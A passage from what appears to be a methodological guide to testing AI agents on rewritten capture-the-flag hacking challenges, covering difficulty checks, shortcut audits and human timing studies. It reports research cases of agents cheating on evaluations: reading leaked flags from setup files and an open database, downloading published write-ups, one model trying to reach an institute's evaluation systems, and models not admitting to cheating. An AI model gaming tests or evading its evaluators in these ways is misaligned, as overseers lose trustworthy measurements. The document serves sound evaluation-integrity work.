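If the tester fails, the evaluator still has to find out why. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues had two people independently try to adapt each exploit, with an hour for each attempt. Of the 297 older releases they examined, 34 were impossible to build. On another 53, the vulnerable code seemed reachable, but neither person produced a working exploit. The researchers recorded both groups as inconclusive. An evaluator should likewise record a variant as inconclusive if one person fails to solve it in an afternoon, then show that person the reference solution and ask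 which step they could not have worked out. If the tester succeeds, the supplied materials are sufficient, but one solver's time is weak evidence of whether the variant is as hard as the original.

### The same exploit at very different levels of difficulty

A variant can pass all the solution checks and still be much harder than the original. For example, the transformations that Honarvar and colleagues made with Evolve-CTF are semantics-preserving. The program still does the same thing, so the same exploit works on every version.

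The tool can make four kinds of insertion:

- Nested loops that never run.
- Conditional blocks that never run, or error-handling blocks wrapped around existing code.
- Extra functions that the program doesn't need.
- Comments that are irrelevant or meaningless, some of them in a mixture of languages.

The tool can also combine all four kinds of insertion, using fewer of each so that the program stays about as long as it would with only one kind. That gives six options, including no insertion. For each, the tool can rename the program's variables, functions and classes first, obfuscate the result afterwards, do both, or do neither. One challenge produces 24 versions, including the original.

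The researchers began with 38 challenges that had Python-based solutions, 18 from Cybench and 20 from InterCode-CTF. They kept the 21 that strong models could already solve reliably, then dropped five from InterCode-CTF. Some of the five contained deliberate syntax errors, so Evolve-CTF could not process them. Others had a faulty reference solution or none that a computer could run. Without a working solution, a model's failure on a rewritten challenge could mean that the rewrite had broken the challenge.

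That left two challenges from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF. The 13 model configurations (nine models, four of them also tested with extra reasoning) made 24,960 attempts in all. The full set of solve rates shows how the changes combine:

| Insertion | No other change | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
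| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

The same attack works on all 24 versions, but the solve rate ranges from 98.0% to 22.9%, so a passing reference solution proves only that a variant is solvable.

Checking each edit separately would not have predicted the results either. The four kinds of insertion lowered the solve rate by 1.0, 2.9, 3.7 and 9.5 points on their own, about 17 in total. Combining them lowered it by 34 points, even though the combination used fewer insertions of each kind and the program was no longer than usual for one kind alone. An evaluator who makes several small edits therefore needs to test the finished variant.

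#### Why the scripts miss the difference

Running a reference solution doesn't test most of the thinking needed to solve a challenge. For example, Primary Knowledge, the other Cybench challenge in the experiment, uses RSA encryption. RSA's security normally depends on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product, but this program uses a single prime, so anyone who notices this can calculate the decryption key directly. A solving script needs only the three numbers in the output file and never has to read the program, so renaming or inserting code in the program doesn't affect the script.

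An agent does have to read the program. On the original, DeepSeek V3.2 displayed the source, noticed the single prime and decrypted the flag. After renaming and all four insertions, the file was too long to display in full. The agent needed a good deal of extra searching, for words such as "encrypt" and "flag", to find the relevant lines scattered between lines 100 and 170. It then worked out the encryption from those lines and solved the challenge.

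Across the experiment, tool calls nearly doubled after all four insertions, and much of the increase came from `grep`, a program that searches text. Agents used it 1,786 times on the versions with insertions, but it was not among the ten most-used tools on the originals. Renaming alone raised total calls only from 4,440 to 4,535.

The edits hardly mattered where solvers didn't need to read the code. The three challenges that nearly all the models solved in every version require little more than running the supplied program. Including them in the average makes the edits' effect look smaller. If agents always solved these three, the solve rate on the other 13 challenges was about 12% after obfuscation, compared with 28.4% overall, and about 56% with all four insertions, compared with 64% overall.

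The results also make it unlikely that agents did worse because memorized flags stopped helping them. The programs did the same thing as before, so the flags presumably stayed the same. A model that had memorized a flag could have submitted it on any version, yet agents rarely solved the obfuscated versions that required them to read the code. These variants would also fail the negative test with the old flag, because that flag would still work. They are useful for studying how well agents cope with messy code, but a memorization test would need new flags as well.

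#### Easy originals and a fixed budget

The experiment could show that a change made challenges harder, but not that it made them easier. Choosing originals that models already solved reliably made sense for a study of whether models cope with added complexity, but it meant the solve rate could rise by only two points. If renaming had made some programs easier to understand, the results would look almost the same. The 97.3% figure after renaming therefore doesn't show that renaming is harmless for harder challenges, where a clearer name might give away the method.

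The other limit is the budget of 200,000 tokens, since any attempt that needs more than that fails. Suppose five attempts on an original need 40,000, 60,000, 90,000, 120,000 and 180,000 tokens, so all five succeed. If the variant needs twice as many tokens, two of the five run out and the solve rate falls from 100% to 60%. With a limit of 400,000, it would stay at 100%.

Comparing the tokens used in successful attempts helps, but it understates the extra work because the longest attempts run out of budget and aren't counted. In this example, the average rises from 98,000 to about 127,000, or 29%, although every attempt needed twice as many tokens. It is better to run both versions with a budget well above what the original needs, record when each attempt succeeds, and plot the share of successes against the tokens used. If the variant's curve eventually reaches the same height as the original's,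 the variant takes more work, but the agents can still solve it.

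## Finding shortcuts and changed hints

A reference solution tests one route to the flag, but an agent will take any route that works. If an edit leaves a shortcut in the variant, agents can solve it without the skill that the original requires. Closing a shortcut that made the original easy makes the variant harder, even though the planted weakness hasn't changed. Added or missing hints can also change the difficulty.

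### How an edit opens or closes a shortcut

An evaluator could easily add a shortcut to Dynastic by accident. Its script begins by importing the message from a file called `secret.py`, which players never receive. To produce the variant's output, the evaluator has to write a new `secret.py` and run the script. Copying the whole folder to the agents' machine would then give them the answer. Deleting `secret.py` first may not be enough, because Python usually saves a compiled copy of an imported file in a folder called `__pycache__`, and the message is still readable there.

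CAISI made a similar mistake when it ran Cybench. It accidentally left a solution string in a task configuration file, and agents found it. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes an agent that ran out of ways to attack a website and began exploring its own machine. It found an open connection to a database about the running agents, which contained the flag. Both leaks came from the evaluator's setup rather than the challenge's planted weakness, so packaging a variant can introduce a leak that the original doesn't have.

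Edits to the program can also create a shortcut. The new version might use a weak parameter, like the XOR key of 0 in picoCTF, or omit a check on who may open the page with the flag. Running the program on a server with less capacity could also create one. In CVE-Bench, a set of tasks built on known software weaknesses, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that trapped a server in an endless loop. It instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted that as a success. CAISI found bypasses like this in at least 4.8% of its CVE-Bench logs, and several models found loopholes in the same tasks.

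Other edits remove an easy way to solve the challenge. In *Cyber Apocalypse 2024*, a player known as oxygen describes solving Lootstash, from the same competition as Dynastic, by listing the program's readable text and searching for "HTB", which begins every flag. This method would fail on a variant that stored its flag in encoded form. In five of the InterCode-CTF challenges that Honarvar and colleagues used, the solver can either work out a password from a check in the code or delete the check. If an edit made the flag depend on the password, only the first method would still work.

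### Which way a leak biases the comparison

Suppose a model with no memory of a challenge would solve half its attempts on either version, and memory raises its solve rate on the original to 70%. Now add a leak that rescues 40% of the attempts that would otherwise fail:

| Where the leak is | Original | Variant | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Original only | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
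| Variant only | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Both versions | 82% | 70% | 12 points |

A leak in only the original makes memorization look greater than it is, and a leak in only the variant hides it. A leak in both versions still hides some of it, because the model fails more often on the variant, so the leak turns more failures into successes there.

A leak can also hide added difficulty, since agents that get stuck are more likely to look for a shortcut. In the most striking case in the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), a model given an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

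The evaluator should remove any leak that comes from the evaluation setup. A shortcut that players used in the original competition is harder to handle, because published write-ups may describe it. Closing it in the original could make a memorized write-up useless, and the test would then fail to detect the memorization. It is probably better to leave the original unchanged and give the variant an equally easy shortcut, or to choose another challenge.

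#### Write-ups on the internet

Agents with internet access can look up published solutions, which mostly helps them on the original challenge. In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 downloaded a Cybench walkthrough, searched it for "HTB" and submitted the flag it found. On a variant, the same search would return the wrong flag. CAISI counts at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs as successes of this kind, but the share can be much higher. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web access and 23 Cybench challenges, and didn't forbid looking up answers. The models recovered 41.5% of the flags, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Kouremetis and colleagues counted a success as cheating even if the agent had only searched for a solution.

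Lee and colleagues found that adding web search to an agent raised its solve rate on NYU-CTF from 12.59% to 24.07%. Some of that gain may have come from legitimate research, but their logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag, which wouldn't work on a variant with a new flag. In the other eight it used a write-up, which might still help. An evaluator who allowed web access could therefore mistake many failed look-ups for the loss of memorized answers.

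Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Under the strictest instructions Kouremetis and colleagues tried, attempts involving web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but attempts in which agents searched their own machine for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Blocking the internet is more reliable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* allows partial access in hacking tests, letting agents install software and visit approved sites.

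Even an approved site can make the original easier than the variant. CAISI counts FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers, as a legitimate aid in cryptography challenges. But if someone added the original's number to FactorDB after the competition, an agent can look up its factors there but won't find the variant's new number. The evaluator should look up both numbers before approving the site.

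### Auditing the two versions

1. List every cue in both versions and mark it as kept, lost or gained.
2. Search everything the agent can reach for the old and new flags.
3. Try generic tools and brute force on both versions, with the same time limit.
4. Ask a tester to get the variant's flag without using the intended route.
5. Run agents on both versions, read the successful transcripts and sort them by route.

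#### Listing the cues

A cue is anything, such as a title, that helps a solver guess what to do or misleads them. For a challenge called Iced Tea, oxygen searched for "Iced Tea encryption" and found a page about a closely related version of the cipher, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. But the title of CTFtime's *Julius' Ancient Script* led a player straight to the Caesar cipher, and an ordinary Caesar shift decoded only some of the letters, which confused the player for a while.

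Cues in a running program are easier to miss. In one of the challenges by Wiz Research and Irregular, an agent recognized Spring Boot, a framework for building web software, from the layout and date format of a "page not found" message. It then went straight to an address where Spring Boot can expose the contents of a server's memory, and found the flag there. A variant with a friendlier error page would have had the same weakness without that cue.

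For Dynastic, suppose that the evaluator has also renamed the functions and tidied the script. The list might begin like this:

| Cue | Original | Variant | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Dynastic", a faint hint at emperors | "Night Post" | Lost |
| Story | A picture of a Roman emperor | No Roman reference | Lost |
| Main function | `encrypt` | `encipher` | Kept |
| Helper functions | `to_identity_map`, `from_identity_map` | `letter_to_number`, `number_to_letter` | Gained |
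| Unused import of a random-number function | Present | Removed | Lost |
| Note about the flag format in the output file | Present | Present | Kept |
| First letter of the message | Not shifted | Shifted by 7 | Lost |

Counting the marked changes would be misleading because they don't all make the variant harder. For example, a solver could wrongly infer from the unused import that the cipher involves random numbers, so removing it probably makes the variant easier. Next to each change, the evaluator should write what a solver could have inferred from the original cue, and then restore or replace the cues that matter.

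#### Searching for the flag

The variant's message begins with `THE_KEY`, so these commands would find many of the likely leaks:

```
grep -raF 'THE_KEY' /home /opt /srv /tmp /etc
env | grep -F 'THE_KEY'
git log --all -S'THE_KEY'
```

The first searches files, including compiled ones such as the copy in `__pycache__`. The second checks environment variables, settings that programs can read. The third, run inside a project folder, searches its version history, where a deleted file can survive. The evaluator should add any other folders the agent can read, then search again for the old message, and for the new one reversed and in common encodings. The search is worth running both from the agent's account and as an administrator, because an agent may gain extra privileges.

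Challenges usually run in a container, a packaged system built in layers. A file deleted in a later build step remains in an earlier layer, so if agents can download the container, the evaluator should check the earlier layers too. The evaluator should also list the network connections available from the agent's machine, since a search of its files would have missed the database that Wiz Research and Irregular left open.

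#### Attacking the variant another way

Generic tools include programs that extract readable text, decode common ciphers, factor numbers and scan websites. For Dynastic, a short script could try all 26 starting shifts and pick out the result that reads as English. The script works on both versions without the solver finding the number 7 in the code, so this route is about equally easy on each. If a tool solves only one version, the evaluator has found a difference to fix.

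The tester in step 4 should know the intended solution and avoid using it, unlike the tester who attempts the variant blind. An experienced penetration tester had solved all the challenges by Wiz Research and Irregular before the agents tried them, but the database leak was discovered only when an agent used it. The tester should therefore work inside the agent's environment, and ideally spend as long attacking the original as the variant.

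### Sorting successful runs by route

Agents will find some shortcuts that testers miss, so the evaluator also has to read the transcripts to see how they got each flag. Milner and colleagues look for the first genuine exploit and the first appearance of the flag. A run counts as a genuine solve if the flag comes from the target after an exploit. If the flag comes from the target without an exploit, the challenge may have exposed it. A flag can also come from an outside source or first appear in the model's own reasoning. When it first appears in the reasoning, a human decides whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

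Models used an exploit to get 72.9% of the 1,056 flags in the study, and human reviewers confirmed that models had derived another 10.9% by reasoning. Most of the rest (151) were exposed flags, and only 17 involved recall or looking up the answer. Shortcuts in the challenge or its setup may therefore be a bigger problem for evaluators than visible recall.

Among the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had some successful runs with evidence of an exploit and some without. A few clean transcripts therefore can't show that a variant has no shortcut.

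Keyword searches help find suspicious runs but are poor at judging them. When Milner and colleagues classified runs by the command that first revealed the flag, their keyword test flagged 28.2% of the runs with an exploit and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. For example, printing a flag file is a normal last step on the target server but a shortcut on the agent's own machine. Kouremetis and colleagues, however, added a keyword search because an AI judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

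The system in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* gives three AI reviewers the transcript, the intended solution and examples of what to flag, then averages their confidence scores. CAISI found that reviewers were much more reliable when they had the intended solution. It also recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and having humans remove the false alarms. When comparing two versions of a challenge, reviewers need the intended solution for the version each transcript comes from. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on real software, also uses an AI judge to check whether the agent used the intended weakness.

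Even when the method and the flag are both correct, reviewers should check that the flag came out of the computation. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a competition entry whose script carried out reasonable steps towards breaking an encrypted message, then printed a flag that someone had typed into the code. Asking the agent is no substitute for this check, since the UK AI Security Institute found that models often didn't admit to cheating.

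#### Comparing the intended solves

Suppose that agents make 50 attempts on each version, and the evaluator sorts the successes:

| Route | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 33 | 22 |
| Leftover file or other shortcut | 2 | 12 |
| All successes | 35 (70%) | 34 (68%) |

Agents solved 66% of attempts on the original as intended but only 44% on the variant, so the two versions may differ in difficulty even though their overall solve rates are similar. The 22-point gap doesn't measure that difference, because some agents that took a shortcut could have solved the challenge as intended. Without the shortcuts, the solve rate could have been anywhere from 66% to 70% on the original and from 44% to 68% on the variant.

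When Kouremetis and colleagues added a simple instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, the share that agents solved without cheating rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Some of the models that had cheated could probably have succeeded legitimately, so it would be wrong to count every shortcut as a failure. The evaluator should close the shortcut and run the test again, since subtracting the suspect solves gives only a range.

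### When a hint also jogs the memory

The emperor in Dynastic's story hints at the Caesar cipher, but the story may also lead a model to reproduce the published solution. The write-ups by oxygen and on CTFtime both print the story alongside the flag, so a model trained on either page could associate the two. Benkraouda and colleagues showed that models can recite some picoCTF flags from descriptions alone. Removing the story takes away both a legitimate hint and a possible cue for a memorized answer. If the solve rate falls, the evaluator can't tell whether losing the hint or losing the cue mattered.

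Names in code cause the same difficulty. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing meaningful names from programs made models worse at predicting what the programs would do, even though the change did not affect how the programs ran. The models may have relied on the names to understand the code, to recognize it, or both.

The evaluator can fix this by replacing the cue with an equally informative one, such as the general who sends coded letters to Rome. To check that the new hint is about as strong, the evaluator could show each story to 20 people who know some cryptography but not the challenge, and ask which cipher they would try first. If 14 name the Caesar cipher after reading about the emperor and 13 after reading about the general, the match looks reasonable, although with so few people a difference of three or four could easily be chance.

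*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment on older code models in which misleading names did more harm than random ones. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) found that random names made models miss 4–5 percentage points more of the algorithms they were looking for, but also made their identifications more accurate. Accuracy may have improved because some of the original names were misleading.

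#### A four-cell test

To measure the two effects separately, the evaluator can write four descriptions and use each with the same files and flag:

| | Hint at the Caesar cipher | No hint |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar story | The original text, with the Roman emperor | The original text, with a wolf in place of the emperor |
| New story | A general sends coded letters to Rome | A sailor sends coded letters home |

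*Elephants Never Forget* (2024), a partial precedent for the four-cell test, gave models well-known data tables in four forms: unchanged, with small changes to the digits, with reworded labels that kept their meaning, and with the labels replaced by codes such as X1. The four-cell test adds a version that is still familiar but has lost its hint.

Here are some invented results for a model that solves Dynastic only some of the time:

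| | Hint | No hint |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar story | 80% | 65% |
| New story | 60% | 45% |

Removing the hint causes a 15-point drop with either story, and replacing the familiar story causes a 20-point drop with or without the hint. An evaluator who had only replaced the original description with the sailor story would have seen a 35-point drop and might have attributed all of it to memorization. Using the general story instead would have produced a 20-point drop.

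The hint's effect will sometimes depend on the story. Suppose the model had scored 78% with the familiar story and no hint. The hint would then add only 2 points with the familiar story but 15 with the new one, perhaps because a model that remembers the solution hardly needs a hint. The 15 points are the better estimate of added difficulty, because it should be measured for a model that has never seen the challenge. That estimate could still be off, because the original files are in all four cells and may by themselves help the model remember the challenge.

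The test also needs many attempts. With 100 in each cell, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 9 points for the hint's average effect and about 18 points for the difference between its two effects, so the 13-point gap between 2 and 15 could be chance.

A title such as Iced Tea needs a different design, because keeping its exact words also keeps the information in them. The evaluator can use a new title in all four cells and supply familiarity by naming the original competition in two of the descriptions. The competition's name may help a model remember the challenge but gives almost no information about the cipher. The hint can then be a separate sentence, such as a reference to a very small encryption algorithm, in one of the two descriptions that name the competition and one of the two that don't.

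## Timing human solvers on both versions

One tester's time can't show whether the variant is as hard as the original, but a group's times might. Timing people also has an advantage over timing AI models, because the evaluator can ask people whether they have seen the original.

Human solve times measure difficulty for people, but the evaluator's claim is about AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks AI progress against the time human experts need for the same tasks, but warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard. A large difference in human times is therefore a good reason to revise the variant, but similar times only partly support the claim that the two versions are equally hard for agents.

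### What competition times measure

A challenge's first solve time is how long the first human team in a competition took to solve it. In Cybench, first solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The measure is good enough for ranking challenges that differ greatly in difficulty. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 solved no challenges with a first solve time above 11 minutes unless they had guidance, but at least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the challenges at or below that time.

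The figures are much rougher than they look. For the Hack The Box competition that included Dynastic, Zhang and colleagues found no published first solve times. They took the eight teams that had solved every challenge, measured their submission times from the start of the competition, and used the shortest time for each challenge. A team that was quickest on Dynastic but failed a harder challenge would not count. For a challenge called MOTP, the only evidence was an announcement, 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition, that four teams had solved it. Because the organizers had released a second wave of challenges at four hours and MOTP was labelled easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed it belonged to that wave and recorded 52 minutes.

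Even an exact first solve time includes more than work on the challenge. The clock starts when the organizers release the challenge, but teams choose what to attempt first. If the fastest team opens Dynastic 25 minutes into the competition and solves it in 5, the first solve time is 30 minutes. Irregular adds that points and time zones affect when teams work on a challenge, and that teams spend some of the time running a solution rather than finding it. A slow brute-force search can therefore make an easy challenge look hard.

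The first solve time also depends on how many teams take part. Suppose the typical team needs an hour and solve times have a plausible spread (a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale). With 100 teams working independently, the fastest will typically take about 5 minutes. With 1,000 teams, the fastest will typically take about 2.5 minutes, though the challenge is no easier. If 1,000 teams attempted two equally hard challenges, chance alone would make one first solve time at least a third longer than the other about half the time.

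The fastest team is also a poor guide to how much a lost hint matters. Peters (2025) notes in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* that first solve times come from the fastest group, whose members may divide up the work, and not from a typical expert. Players that fast may hardly need hints. When Palisade Research, which tests AI capabilities, asked the fastest human teams in a 2025 competition how they had kept up with AI agents, the teams credited long experience and familiarity with the standard techniques. Such a team would probably solve Dynastic just as quickly without the hint about the Roman emperor.

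#### The median participant

Hack The Box estimates difficulty by the median time participants take from first accessing a challenge (downloading its files or starting its server) to submitting the flag. Palisade's researchers adopted this measure in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025). It excludes the delay before a team opens a challenge and depends much less on one exceptional team. But if someone downloads every file at the start and then goes to sleep, the hours asleep still count. People who never submit a flag have no finishing time, so the median presumably leaves them out.

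The median also depends on whose times are included. Petrov and Volkov used data from Cyber Apocalypse 2025, where 8,129 human teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one challenge, with players ranging from casual participants to professionals. Their estimate of the human working time that AI could match stayed within the same order of magnitude when they changed the share of top teams counted as experts. That is reassuring for a broad measure of AI progress, but an evaluator may need to detect a difference of 20% between two versions of a challenge. The text also describes their headline estimate as about an hour for a median participant, while the accompanying chart is labelled as using the top 1% of human teams.

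One way to leave out breaks is to count only active time. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) counted a professional as active if they had typed within a three-minute window. Active time varied widely between participants and did not correlate with success. For a challenge like Dynastic, this measure could also miss the difficult part, because a solver may spend ten minutes looking at the script before typing anything.

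### Why an old time can't serve as the baseline

If the evaluator used past solve times for the original and timed new solvers only on the variant, the two groups would differ in skill, and the newer group would have resources that the older one lacked. Write-ups of the original now exist, so the evaluator can't recreate the old conditions by giving it to people with ordinary internet access. Past solve times are also often unavailable. Peters wanted to collect submission times from past competitions but found most of their websites missing or inaccessible.

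The best players have also become faster. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* reprints a white paper by Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs. Krell used write-ups by a player known as 0xdf to collect first solve times for 423 Hack The Box machines, which are whole computers to break into, released between March 2017 and October 2025. The time to gain full control fell by about 16.5% a year. The table compares median times before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

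| Difficulty | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54.8 minutes | 28.9 minutes | 47% |
| Medium | 106.0 minutes | 72.5 minutes | 32% |
| Hard | 261.1 minutes | 191.1 minutes | 27% |
| Insane | 926.6 minutes | 302.5 minutes | 67% |

Krell thinks AI is the best explanation but acknowledges that the data are only correlational. The table is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because a steady fall of 16.5% a year would lower times by about 54% over the roughly 4.3 years between the midpoints of the two periods. Three of the four falls are smaller than that. More players, better tools and more published write-ups could all have contributed, and the release date accounts for only 12% of the variation in solve times.

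The trend matters more to an evaluator than its cause. Suppose the fastest player took 60 minutes to solve an original challenge in 2021. If the same trend applied, an equally hard variant would take about 24 minutes in 2026, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the variant was much easier. Even if a variant took 2026 players twice as long as the original would take them, the fastest time would be under 50 minutes, so the variant would still look easier. If a model then solved the variant less often than the original, the evaluator might blame memorization when the real cause was the added difficulty.

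There is no standard correction for AI help because its effect depends on the solver and the tool. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a Hack The Box competition with 36 challenges, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. *AI vs. human* (Milburn, 2026) puts the largest gain at 4.1 times as much output. But stronger teams may have been more likely to use agents, or better at setting them up.

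A randomized trial suggested the opposite. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave only half of 157 participants access to AI chatbots. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and more technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so random assignment no longer fully ensures that the groups are comparable. For example, if AI helped weaker participants finish, but slowly, their times would make AI look less useful.

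The help that AI gives can also improve quickly. The participants had eight hours and models from 2025, and almost none completed the harder challenges. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that runs commands itself. It solved each one in under an hour with little human guidance. When a person uses such an agent, their solve time mostly measures the agent's ability.

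### Designing a new study

The evaluator needs to time both versions in the same period, under the same conditions and with comparable solvers. If that is too expensive, SOLVE ratings can be used instead, though they depend on judgement.

The main difficulty is that solve times vary widely between people. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives human solve times for five challenges, and on four of them the standard deviation was about as large as the mean or larger. One challenge took 1.78 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1.76 hours. Beginners averaged 3 hours on it and experts about 37 minutes, so a few extra beginners in one group could easily outweigh a real difference between the versions.

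With that much variation, 20 people on each version would leave the ratio of typical times uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, at 90% confidence. The number of people to recruit depends on the equivalence margin for human times, which the evaluator should set before the study starts. For example, the margin could require the median time on the variant to be within 25% of the median on the original.

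#### Choosing and assigning people

Before assigning people to a version, the evaluator should exclude anyone who has seen the original or a write-up of it. Asking directly about Dynastic would give people a name to search for, so it is better to show them a list of competitions and challenges, including some that the study won't use, and ask which they know. Afterwards, the evaluator can ask whether anything looked familiar. Removing people only at that stage is risky, because someone who has seen the original will probably recognize it more readily than the variant. The evaluator would then remove more of the experienced players from the group given the original than from the group given the variant. It's best to report the results both with and without the people who found something familiar.

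If there is only one challenge, each person should attempt only one version, since the first attempt would teach them how to solve the other. The evaluator can pair people with similar experience and toss a coin to decide which person in each pair gets the original.

With several challenges, a crossover design makes better use of each person. Everyone attempts some originals and some variants but never both versions of the same challenge. In this invented example, the variants take 20% longer than the originals, and the people in group 2 happen to be slower, needing 25% more time for everything:

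| | Challenge A | Challenge B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Original: 20 minutes | Variant: 48 minutes |
| Group 2 | Variant: 30 minutes | Original: 50 minutes |

The variant seems to take 1.5 times as long as the original on challenge A and 0.96 times as long on challenge B. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives the true figure, 1.2. Group 2's slowness cancels out because it raises one ratio and lowers the other by the same factor.

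The cancellation works only if group 2 is slower by about the same factor on both challenges. If its members are good at cryptography and poor at web security, some of the difference between the groups will remain. The result is also an average over the challenges, so it could hide that one variant is much harder than its original and another much easier. To make a claim about each challenge separately, an evaluator needs enough people on each one.

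The order should vary between people, because they get tired or warm up. The challenges should also depend on different tricks. If challenge B uses another shifting cipher, anyone who has just solved Dynastic will have a head start.

#### Tools, AI access and the clock

All solvers should have the same kind of machine, software, permitted reference material and number of flag submissions. Like the agents, they should work without web access, but copies of the documentation for Python and the installed tools are a reasonable replacement. The evaluator should also reset the challenge for each new solver, because Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use the progress that another had left behind on a target system.

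Solvers should work with AI assistants turned off, as the tester who attempted the variant blind did. Suppose that people without AI would take 30 minutes on either version, but an assistant that has memorized the original cuts the time on that version to 20. The variant then looks 50% harder. An evaluator who relied on that comparison would wrongly attribute part of a model's drop in solve rate to added difficulty, when the gap in human times came from the assistant's memory of the original.

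An evaluator may have a good reason to allow AI, such as wanting to know how hard the variant is for people working the way they normally do. Everyone then needs the same model version, settings and usage limit. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind, and versioned infrastructure is among the solutions they describe. Refusals also add noise. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Results obtained with AI would describe people using that assistant and would not replace a comparison without AI.

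The clock should start when the person opens the challenge and stop when they submit the correct flag. Recording script run time separately helps show whether a variant needs more thought or only more computation. There should also be a time limit long enough for most people to finish. If Dynastic takes most of the chosen group about 15 minutes, an hour is probably enough.

#### People who don't finish

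Dropping failed attempts understates added difficulty, just as it does when agents run out of tokens, but it is common. METR, for example, estimates how long software tasks take people by timing about four attempts per task. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR combines only the successful times, using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long times than an ordinary average does. For 29% of its tasks, it instead uses a value supplied by an expert.

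Suppose nine people attempt the original and nine equally skilled people attempt a variant that takes everyone 50% longer. The time limit is 100 minutes.

| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes each person would need with no limit | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 96, 120, 150 | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90, 120, 144, 180, 225 |
| People who finish in time | 7 | 5 |
| Median time of those who finish | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
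| Median time of all nine | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |

Among those who finish, the variant seems to take only 20% longer. The evaluator can still find the correct median for all nine people, because it is the fifth-fastest time and everyone who ran out of time needed more than 100 minutes. That median is 60 minutes on the original and 90 on the variant.

Statisticians call an unfinished time like this *censored*, meaning that the true value is known only to be above some figure. If some people leave before the time limit, the usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It tracks the share of people who have not yet solved the challenge and updates that share at each solve:

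**new share unsolved = old share × (1 − people solving now ÷ people still working)**

If ten people start and one solves the challenge after 20 minutes, the share unsolved falls to 90%. If another person leaves at 25 minutes without solving it, eight people are still working when someone solves it at 30 minutes, so the share falls to 90% × 7/8, or about 79%. Plotting this share for both versions shows whether one takes longer throughout or only keeps the slowest solvers from finishing. If fewer than half of the people finish, there is no median solve time, but the evaluator can still compare the shares that have solved each version after 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

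The method assumes that people who leave early would have done about as well as those who stay. That is doubtful, since people often give up because they are stuck. The evaluator can pay people to stay until the limit, and can also repeat the analysis, treating everyone who gave up as if they had worked until the limit without solving the challenge.

#### Hints and routes

Two groups can have similar times for different reasons. On the original Dynastic, some people might guess the Caesar cipher from the emperor and lose time when an ordinary Caesar shift fails. On the variant, they might go straight to the script. The evaluator should save each person's commands and ask them afterwards what first suggested the method, which clues they used and how they got the flag. Asking during the attempt could slow them down.

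The evaluator should give everyone who asks for help the same prepared hints in the same order, and record the time of each one. A time of 20 minutes with two hints is not equivalent to 20 minutes with none. The simplest main analysis counts only what people solved before their first hint and treats the rest as unfinished at that point. People who ask for help are often stuck, so the evaluator should handle their attempts like those of people who gave up.

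The records also help the evaluator decide what to change. If the variant takes longer and most people say they didn't know which cipher to try, the new story needs a better hint. If they knew the cipher but misread the new starting shift, the evaluator should look at the script.

### GSM1k: a precedent from mathematics

The most thorough published attempt to match a new test to an old one comes from school mathematics, though its results for AI models are from 2024 and now out of date. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) suspected that models had seen the questions in GSM8K. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, their company, Scale AI, commissioned 1,205 new questions, called GSM1k, to see whether models would do worse on them.

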